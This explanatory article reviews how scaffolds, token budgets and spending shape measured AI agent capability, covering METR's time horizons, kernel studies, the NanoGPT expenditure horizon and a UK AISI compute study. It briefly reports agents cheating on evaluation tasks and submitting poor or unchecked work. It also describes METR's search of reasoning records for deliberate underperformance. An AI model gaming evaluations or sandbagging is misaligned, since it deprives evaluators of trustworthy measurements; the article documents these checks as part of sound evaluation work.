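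overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 10% of a program's running time speeds up the whole program by only about 5%. Agarwal and colleagues measured seven real workloads and found that faster kernels could affect between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. Language models spend most of their time in matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts have already optimised. The realistic overall gain for these models was about 1%. For recommendation systems, the team projected 8.6%.

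*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with five agents, some of which spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each operation. It compared their kernels with those in widely used software for running AI models, which avoids the problem of naive baselines. Four of the agents still achieved average speedups of between 1.6 and 6.6 times on individual kernels, which suggests that METR's doubts about what such agents could achieve were too strong. But only 22 of 110 sets of kernels worked in complete models without changes. After Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, the largest overall speedup was 1.25 times.

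Better scaffolds were still making a difference in 2026. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), six coding agents reached at most about 10% of the chip's theoretical speed on operations taken from real use. In a case study in the same paper, a more specialised agent that used a library of expert advice and repeated measurement matched or beat hand-tuned kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.12 to 29.68 times over the baselines supplied for a contest. The best kernels came from agents that had suggestions and reference code from human experts, so the model and scaffold don't account for all of the speedup.

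A scaffold's main benefit may not appear in a speedup score. Oliaro and colleagues compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with KDA, which puts the same Claude model in a scaffold that adds planning and review. On the largest components they tested separately, Claude Code's kernels averaged a speedup of 4.74 and KDA's averaged 3.05. KDA's kernels worked in all 11 complete models after the faulty ones had been removed, while Claude Code's worked in six.

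## 2025 to early 2026: scaffolds in METR's time-horizon measurements

In the kernel study, agents did far better with an improved scaffold and hundreds of attempts than they had in earlier tests. A month later, in March 2025, METR published what has become its best-known result, a measurement covering many more kinds of software work. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks and calculated a time horizon for each agent.

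If a few weeks of work on the scaffold could double these time horizons, they would be a poor measure of what the models can do. METR has looked for such gains several times since. In its most direct test, in February 2026, it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From success rates to a horizon

The original test has 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of longer software tasks, and take a person between a minute and 30 hours. One of them, a nine-minute task, is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven tasks in the test are the RE-Bench problems.

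Each agent attempts each task about eight times. Every run counts as a success or a failure, even if the task has a graded score. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of the experts who worked for seven to nine hours.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to the results. It gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own h, which is its 50% time horizon, and its own β, which determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero, so p is 0.5.

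The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio for o1 was five, β was about 0.86, and the agent would complete eight-minute tasks about 80% of the time and two-hour tasks about 28% of the time. If a better scaffold doubled its 50% horizon to 78 minutes, its success rate on two-hour tasks would rise to about 41%, or about 13 more successes in every hundred runs.

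The horizon reflects average performance, so an agent gets no extra credit for succeeding once in eight runs. Repeated attempts would also help less than a 50% success rate might suggest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks were coin flips, taking the best of five attempts would raise the score on the whole group from 50% to about 66%, compared with 97% if every task were a coin flip.

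### Modular, ReAct and Triframe

Kwa and colleagues ran most models in Modular, the basic scaffold that later worked badly for DeepSeek-V3. It lets the model run Python code and terminal commands, one at a time, and shortens the prompt when the text no longer fits. It repeats the loop described for info.txt until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. METR now uses ReAct instead, which has nearly the same loop and is named after a research method that alternates written reasoning with actions.

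Triframe adds the selection stage described for DeepSeek-V3, in which the model rates each of six possible commands twice before every action. Suppose a program crashes because a file is missing, and the model first proposes running the program again. Modular would do that. In Triframe, that command might get ratings of −1 and 0 (an average of −0.5), while a command to list the files in the folder gets 2 and 1 (an average of 1.5), so the scaffold would list the files.

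METR built Triframe for o1-preview and now considers it suited to reasoning models in general. Kwa and colleagues used Triframe for o1 and a similar scaffold called Duet for o1-preview, because both models seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to what happened in their environment.

Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an unsuccessful action was the cause in 12 of 31 failures for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but in 2 of 32 for o1. They took this as evidence that newer models adapt better to mistakes. But GPT-4 ran in the Modular scaffold and o1 in Triframe, which should make such repetition rarer with any model because half of its proposals depart from the current plan. Switching from Modular to Triframe had also helped DeepSeek-V3, which kept repeating failed actions. Some of the improvement that Kwa and colleagues credit to the model may therefore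 come from the scaffold.

o1's most common failure was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of the 32 runs. The agent would submit a nonsensical answer, or one it hadn't checked. Picking the best of six commands doesn't obviously help with this, since a model that wrongly thinks it has finished may also rate the command to submit highly.

### Uneven effort, cheap runs

Kwa and colleagues write that good elicitation can make a very large difference to a model's performance. They spent about two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the other models the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. They developed the scaffolds on separate practice tasks to avoid overfitting, and describe the resulting horizons as a reasonable lower bound.

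The uneven effort makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. GPT-4o's horizon was about 9 minutes and o1's was about 39. The difference includes any benefit o1 got from Triframe and from the extra weeks of work. Kwa and colleagues give no score for GPT-4o in Triframe, so we can't tell how large that benefit was.

This matters less for METR's main finding, that horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. If better scaffolds had doubled every model's horizon, models would have reached each horizon about seven months earlier, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if newer models had consistently benefited more or less from elicitation than older ones.

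More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer paid $143.61 an hour would cost for the same task. For a two-hour task, that is less than $29, compared with $287 for the engineer. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the agents could have cost much more to run and still competed with people on price.

Raising the token limit alone would not have used that money well, because most models' success rates stopped rising far below their existing limit. An agent that submits an answer after using a tenth of its budget won't benefit from a larger one unless the scaffold puts the remaining tokens to good use, such as by starting the task again and comparing the results. METR had done this on RE-Bench but not for the time horizons.

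### Looking for missed ability in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how it checks whether a published horizon is too low. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR tried two other scaffolds, Codex and a simple one with autocompaction, which shortens the record of a long run so that the agent can keep working. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and METR estimated the time horizon with Codex at less than an hour. These results are preliminary because METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. It had also spent much less time improving the autocompaction scaffold than its usual one.

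METR allowed the agent 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation. Part of the increase only made up for a technical limitation. The Triframe scaffold generates alternative answers, and some interfaces let a scaffold request several answers to one prompt at once. The interface METR used for this model did not, so Triframe used more tokens for every action.

METR checked whether the token budget was large enough by plotting the time horizon at each level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. A curve that is still climbing steeply at the limit suggests that the agent needed more tokens. The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose only modestly after 5 million tokens. Some models' curves jump at the end because the scaffold reminds them to submit when they are nearly out of tokens. Agents may also pace themselves to fit their budget, so the early part of the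 curve probably understates how well they would do with a smaller budget.

Faulty tasks were another possible cause of a low score. METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. It also had to decide how to treat 14 runs in which the agent had cheated, which it counted as failures in the main result. These decisions moved the estimate a good deal:

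| How METR calculated the horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Without the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR warns that the procedure is biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs. Still, a 28% gain from a new scaffold would be no larger than the gain from deleting seven tasks.

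METR also sought information from OpenAI, which said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. These statements are useful because OpenAI's own engineers are most likely to know of a better scaffold. But METR did not verify the statements, and the first does not cover techniques that help only moderately. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

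A model that deliberately underperformed would get a low score however good the scaffold was. METR searched 81 records of the model's reasoning for signs of this and found none, but METR calls this evidence weak.

METR concluded that a different scaffold might raise the horizon but was unlikely to change its view of the risk. Its pessimistic forecast for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, which left some room for error because METR considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophes it was assessing. If METR had missed a scaffold gain of 1.4 times, that would use up most of the room. A doubling would take the forecast to almost 27 hours, beyond the range METR had judged safe, though METR did not say that 27 hours would be dangerous. METR also expected agents to do worse in messy real-world work than on its tasks, which added some margin.

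### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Readers of METR's results often asked whether METR should use simple scaffolds when companies had put so much work into their own. METR had already tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 without seeing a major improvement. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR ran a fuller comparison on the new version of its task suite.

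| Scaffold | Model in the test | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Claude Opus 4.5 | One action at a time |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | One action at a time, with subagents for searching code or planning |
| Triframe | GPT-5 | Rates several possible actions and runs the best |
| Codex | GPT-5 | One action at a time, with a better file editor |

According to METR, Claude Code and Codex also have much more elaborate prompts, which tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has optimised its scaffold for its own models, while METR has not tuned its general scaffolds to any one family of models.

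Jurkovic made small changes so that the company scaffolds could run in METR's system. One change let the agent see how much of its token budget remained. He then looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's scaffold, and read those runs to find technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained an extra space or line break, so he rescored those runs. He also checked for cheating.

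Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample imitates running the whole test again. METR randomly draws groups of similar tasks from its results, then tasks within those groups, then runs of those tasks. It can draw the same group, task or run more than once, so the samples differ slightly. METR draws many samples and calculates the horizons from each. If one scaffold were clearly better, its horizon would be longer in nearly every sample.

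Claude Code and ReAct were nearly even, with a 50.7% split. With GPT-5, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, beat Codex in 85.5% of samples. That difference is not significant by the usual standard, which would require Codex to win in fewer than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of samples.

Neither figure measures the size of a difference. A scaffold that makes every horizon 5% longer could win in almost all samples if the measurements were precise enough, and one that makes them 50% longer could fall short of significance if the measurements were noisy. METR's data therefore give no reason to prefer Claude Code or ReAct, but the 50.7% doesn't show that the two are equally good.

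Jurkovic also checked the token budgets, which were 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 in both scaffolds and 16 million for GPT-5. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million, so he repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. The repeat is better evidence than the shape of the curve because the agent had the larger budget and could plan around it.

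METR also has preliminary measurements with its two scaffolds swapped. Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 seems to do better in Triframe. METR gives no figures, but the results fit what it saw with DeepSeek-V3, where the best scaffold depended on both the model and the task. So METR compared each company's scaffold with what seems to be the better of its own two for that model.

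### How large a gain would have to be

A scaffold could make a real difference that METR's test would miss. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that many people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons.

The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extends by a factor of about 2.2 on either side of the central estimate. If METR ran one model in two scaffolds and each horizon had an independent error of that size, one horizon would have to be about three times as long as the other for the difference to be significant.

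The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard will lower both horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models for this reason. If the correlation is 0.8, which is only a guess, the factor falls from 3 to about 1.6. A gain of that size equals about five months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. METR doesn't say whether it used the same tasks for both scaffolds in each bootstrap sample, and it doesn't give a confidence interval for the difference. Whether the factor is 3 or 1.6, a gain of 20% or 30% from Claude Code would be easy to miss.

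Adding tasks would help more than repeating the same ones, because repeated runs can't show how an agent would do on other tasks of the same length. METR has increased the number of tasks since 2025, and its current procedure runs each task six times.

Even a clear gain may be hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and found that tasks get steadily harder for AI over most of the range but barely harder between 2 and 30 minutes.

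A small improvement can therefore move a weak agent across that whole range. If a new scaffold raised GPT-4's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, the agent might be only slightly better. GPT-5 would need a much larger improvement to go from two hours to eight, although the multiple is about the same. So a fourfold gain on an old model doesn't mean that similar work on a newer one will also multiply its horizon by four.

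The human times are uncertain too. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's figure. Errors in these times affect both scaffolds in a comparison, so they distort each scaffold's time horizon more than the difference between the two.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) described this larger suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An agent that already completes most of the longest tasks has few failures left for a better scaffold to fix.

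### Whether similar scores mean little remains to be gained

Jurkovic concluded that Claude Code and Codex don't make a huge difference to the time horizons of these two models, and that the same is probably true of other recent models. This is reasonable evidence that METR hasn't missed an easy gain. ReAct is about as simple as a scaffold can be, so Claude Code should have beaten it if subagents, to-do lists or long, careful prompts added a lot on these tasks. The question in METR's 2024 protocol is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score, and a widely used scaffold is one of the quickest things such a team could try.

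But all four scaffolds could miss the same ability. Each gives the model a single attempt, lets it edit files and run commands, and accepts whatever it submits. None runs the whole task many times and keeps the best result, as METR did with kernels, or uses a model that METR has fine-tuned for these tasks. If an ability appears only with repeated runs or fine-tuning, low scores on all four scaffolds are hardly better evidence that the model lacks it than a low score on one.

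The company scaffolds were also at a disadvantage because people usually use them interactively and check on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, it used most of its limited number of queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

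Some of these mistakes look easy to fix, and METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could make it moderately better. The test is therefore better evidence about ready-made scaffolds with light adaptation than about what an engineer could achieve in a month of adapting one to these tasks.

GPT-5 may also have been the wrong model for Codex, since OpenAI has a version called GPT-5-Codex. Jurkovic doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. METR's November result somewhat supports this view, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the Codex line, did badly in Codex. But that result may have been too low if the scoring problems Jurkovic later found were already present.

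Other tests give more reason for caution. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models in different scaffolds on several sets of tasks. After controlling for cost and task set, they found that scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in scores than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

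These findings conflict with METR's less than they first appear to. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. They note that another baseline would give different results and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted. METR compared general coding scaffolds on general coding tasks, with a baseline it had been improving for years. The hundredfold difference is in cost, which doesn't affect METR's time horizon as long as the agent has enough tokens.

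Gundlach and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. They recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. METR now does something close to this. It chooses a scaffold for each new model on METR's development set, where a lucky result can't inflate the final score.

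### Several models, open internet and better resources

Some experienced users of coding agents object more broadly that testing one model alone in an unfamiliar folder shows little about the limits of current AI. They get their best results by combining models with different strengths, preparing the code so that agents can work with it easily, and giving the agents whatever they need from the internet.

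METR's tests already include some of this. Claude Code can delegate to subagents, Triframe calls the model several times for each action, and some tasks require information from the internet. The remaining restrictions are partly deliberate. Kwa and colleagues gave the agents the same resources as the people they timed, because a time horizon is meant to compare the two. If the agents had reference code and expert notes that the people lacked, a two-hour horizon would no longer mean that an agent can do what a person does in two hours. But the highest score is more useful than a fair comparison to someone worried about what a well-equipped group could do with a model.

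One METR calculation gives a rough idea of what combining models might add. For each task, METR took the best result from any agent. This hypothetical composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours in November 2025, almost four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Different agents clearly solve different tasks. But METR picked the best agent after seeing the results, so the figure includes a lot of luck and possibly some cheating. A real team would have to choose a model before the task or recognise the best answer afterwards. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that came close to 10 hours with a single attempt at each task.

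## July 2026: scores measured against money spent

METR's time horizons don't specify how much an agent should spend on a task. This matters little when more spending wouldn't help, as when METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens and its horizon barely changed. It matters more on tasks like the kernel problems, where performance was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such tasks called the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which an agent and a human make the same progress on a problem. The agent gets further than the human on budgets below that amount, and the human gets further on budgets above it.

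### Finding the crossing point

The calculation needs a curve of the agent's results against its spending, and an estimate of what people charge for a little more progress. Suppose engineers charge $1,000 for every 1% they cut from a program's running time, and an agent gets these invented results:

| Money spent | Agent's improvement | Human improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
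| $2,000 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| $3,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| $4,000 | 3.1% | 4.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, the largest amount with which the agent makes at least as much improvement as the human does with the same amount.

At its horizon, the agent no longer saves any money. The best plan in this example is to stop the agent when it has cost about $1,000 and then hire people. By that point it has made a 2.2% improvement that would have cost $2,200 in wages, a saving of $1,200. METR (2026) lists this saving as a separate measure in a note on ways to score agents.

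A horizon exists only if the agent's curve flattens sooner than the human one. If the agent does better at every budget, the curves never cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small error moves the crossing point a long way. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) explains why agents' curves might flatten. Each generation of models makes the improvements within its reach and then quickly reaches diminishing returns, so paying for a second agent doesn't double the gain. A forum version of the post, *An apple picking model for AI R and D* (2026), loosely estimates that the agents of March 2026 could do the equivalent of about a month of professional work of this kind before they would need stronger models or better scaffolds.

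### The price of human progress

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive records.

To estimate the cost of this progress, METR asked two leading contributors how long six of their records had taken. Together, the six took about 142 hours and produced a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and related discussion, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

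This price is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the correction factor alone runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the price anywhere between about $1,600 and $3,900. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas for the speedrun. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that contributors reported for an average record. If this is typical, human progress costs about twice as much as METR assumed, and the agents compare better with people than METR found.

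### Six runs of up to $10,000

METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each made one run, starting from the 78th record, a program with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chip time over five days. The scaffold gave the agent 32 H100 chips, let it run experiments in parallel and score its programs any number of times, and prompted it to continue if it declared itself finished too early.

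METR then reran every program that seemed to be an improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose gains disappeared on retesting, had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. These gains are about the size of one or two human contributions. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun, so it concluded that the effect of agents working alone on its progress had so far been minimal.

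The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes. GPT-5.5 had timed the steps of the training run and rewritten the code that loads the data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". Opus 4.8 had given a larger share of the training to the final stage and so needed about 60 fewer steps. The maintainer would have rejected other changes as brittle, such as a trick that stops training when the model first reaches the target. About 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to merge. If only that share counted, their horizons would be at most about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

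METR had also tried starting from a much older record, but the agents seemed to recall later ones. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. METR discarded those runs and found no sign that any model could recall records after the 78th.

### Where the agents' curves flattened

METR reports that the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time spending doubled. It also describes the agents' progress as L-shaped, with training times that fall quickly and then level off. METR recalculated the two best agents' horizons for a lower and a higher price of human labour, which lets a reader work out where those agents levelled off. The agent and the human are equal at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the price of a 1% improvement gives the agent's speedup at that point.

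| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The curves for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both nearly flattened well before $10,000. Opus 4.8 gained 1.2 percentage points between $120 and $3,300, and only about 0.1 after that. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing after $2,300. Each model had only one run, so some of these differences could be luck. The $14,400 is above METR's stated limit, so either the run went over budget or METR extended the curve.

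Testing at a single budget would not have shown how the results changed with spending. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead when each agent had $160, but Opus 4.8 led by about 0.4 points at $3,300. A test at only $10,000 per agent would have given the right order without showing that a third of the money was enough.

Converting the curves into horizons makes them easier to interpret but less reliable, because a horizon also depends on the uncertain price of human labour. Raising that price from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 27, even though the agent's performance is unchanged.

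As with METR's token curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the early part of each curve may understate what an agent could do with a small budget, because METR took it from a single long run. In its note on measures, METR recommends telling agents and people their budget in advance, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

### Larger token budgets on other tests

NanoGPT is a single problem, so it can't show how often a larger budget helps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this across several fields for the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4) on five tests, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run.

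An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. When the prompt got too long, the scaffold shortened the record of the agent's work. In half the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, gave its score. In the other runs, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget other testers typically use (or the top of their range) to the largest budget in the study. The last column divides that rise by the number of times the budget doubled.

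| Test | Typical budget | Largest budget | Rise in score (points) | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
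| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Terminal-Bench's small gain came with a budget increase of only about a third. Per doubling of the budget, it gained more than Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure calls for some caution because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a rise of 11.7 points means solving about 1.4 more.

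McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two hacking tests. On a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Some of these gains, like those in best-of-k scores, would be hard to use without an answer key, because an agent got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later submitted a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the agent learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't.

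A low budget can also hide progress between models. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving relatively early, while most later models could still benefit from more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while gains from using fewer tokens were less consistent. They recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets.

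McFadyen and colleagues' results also qualify what METR found on RE-Bench in late 2024, when sixteen short runs beat one long one by a wide margin. The researchers split each test's largest budget among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The benefit tended to be smaller for newer models on all five tests. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, presumably because a tenth of the budget was too little for the hardest problems.

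### What a better scaffold could change

METR gave all six NanoGPT agents the same scaffold, so the curves show how scores varied with spending but not how much more engineering would add. The $10,000 budget for each run covers tokens and chips but not the engineers who built the scaffold. At $150 an hour, four more weeks of an engineer's time would cost $24,000, more than twice that budget, although METR could reuse the work with every model.

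METR considers its scaffold inefficient. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had 32 chips available at all times. METR expects a better scaffold to make the same progress for less money without changing the horizon much, and the figures for Opus 4.8 support this. Its best speedup was 1.44%, which people would charge $3,600 to achieve. Even if the agent reached that speedup for free, its horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,600.

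The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. It suggests that Opus 5's efficiency would affect the horizon, since Anthropic says the model performs similarly with 26% fewer compute steps. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.8's, that saving alone would hardly matter. To change the horizon much, Opus 5 would have to find speedups that Opus 4.8 missed.

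METR also thinks a better scaffold is unlikely to raise the maximum speedup, but it has much less evidence for this. In an earlier version, each agent had eight chips instead of 32. METR's impression was that the newer scaffold made the agents' experiments slightly more ambitious, but it published no scores comparing the two. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its program, most of them small changes to the same few settings. A scaffold that pushed it to try other kinds of change might have found more speedups, but those attempts might also have failed.

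McFadyen and colleagues also used one scaffold throughout, a simple ReAct loop, and they name this as a limitation. When the agents on FrontierMath learned whether their answers were right, they solved the problem in 65% of runs. In 30%, the scaffold stopped the run because the agent kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. The agent ran out of tokens in only 5%. More tokens would not have helped the agents that were repeating themselves. A scaffold that got them to try another method might have helped, but it would need to do more than suggest one, because the prompt already did that after every wrong answer.
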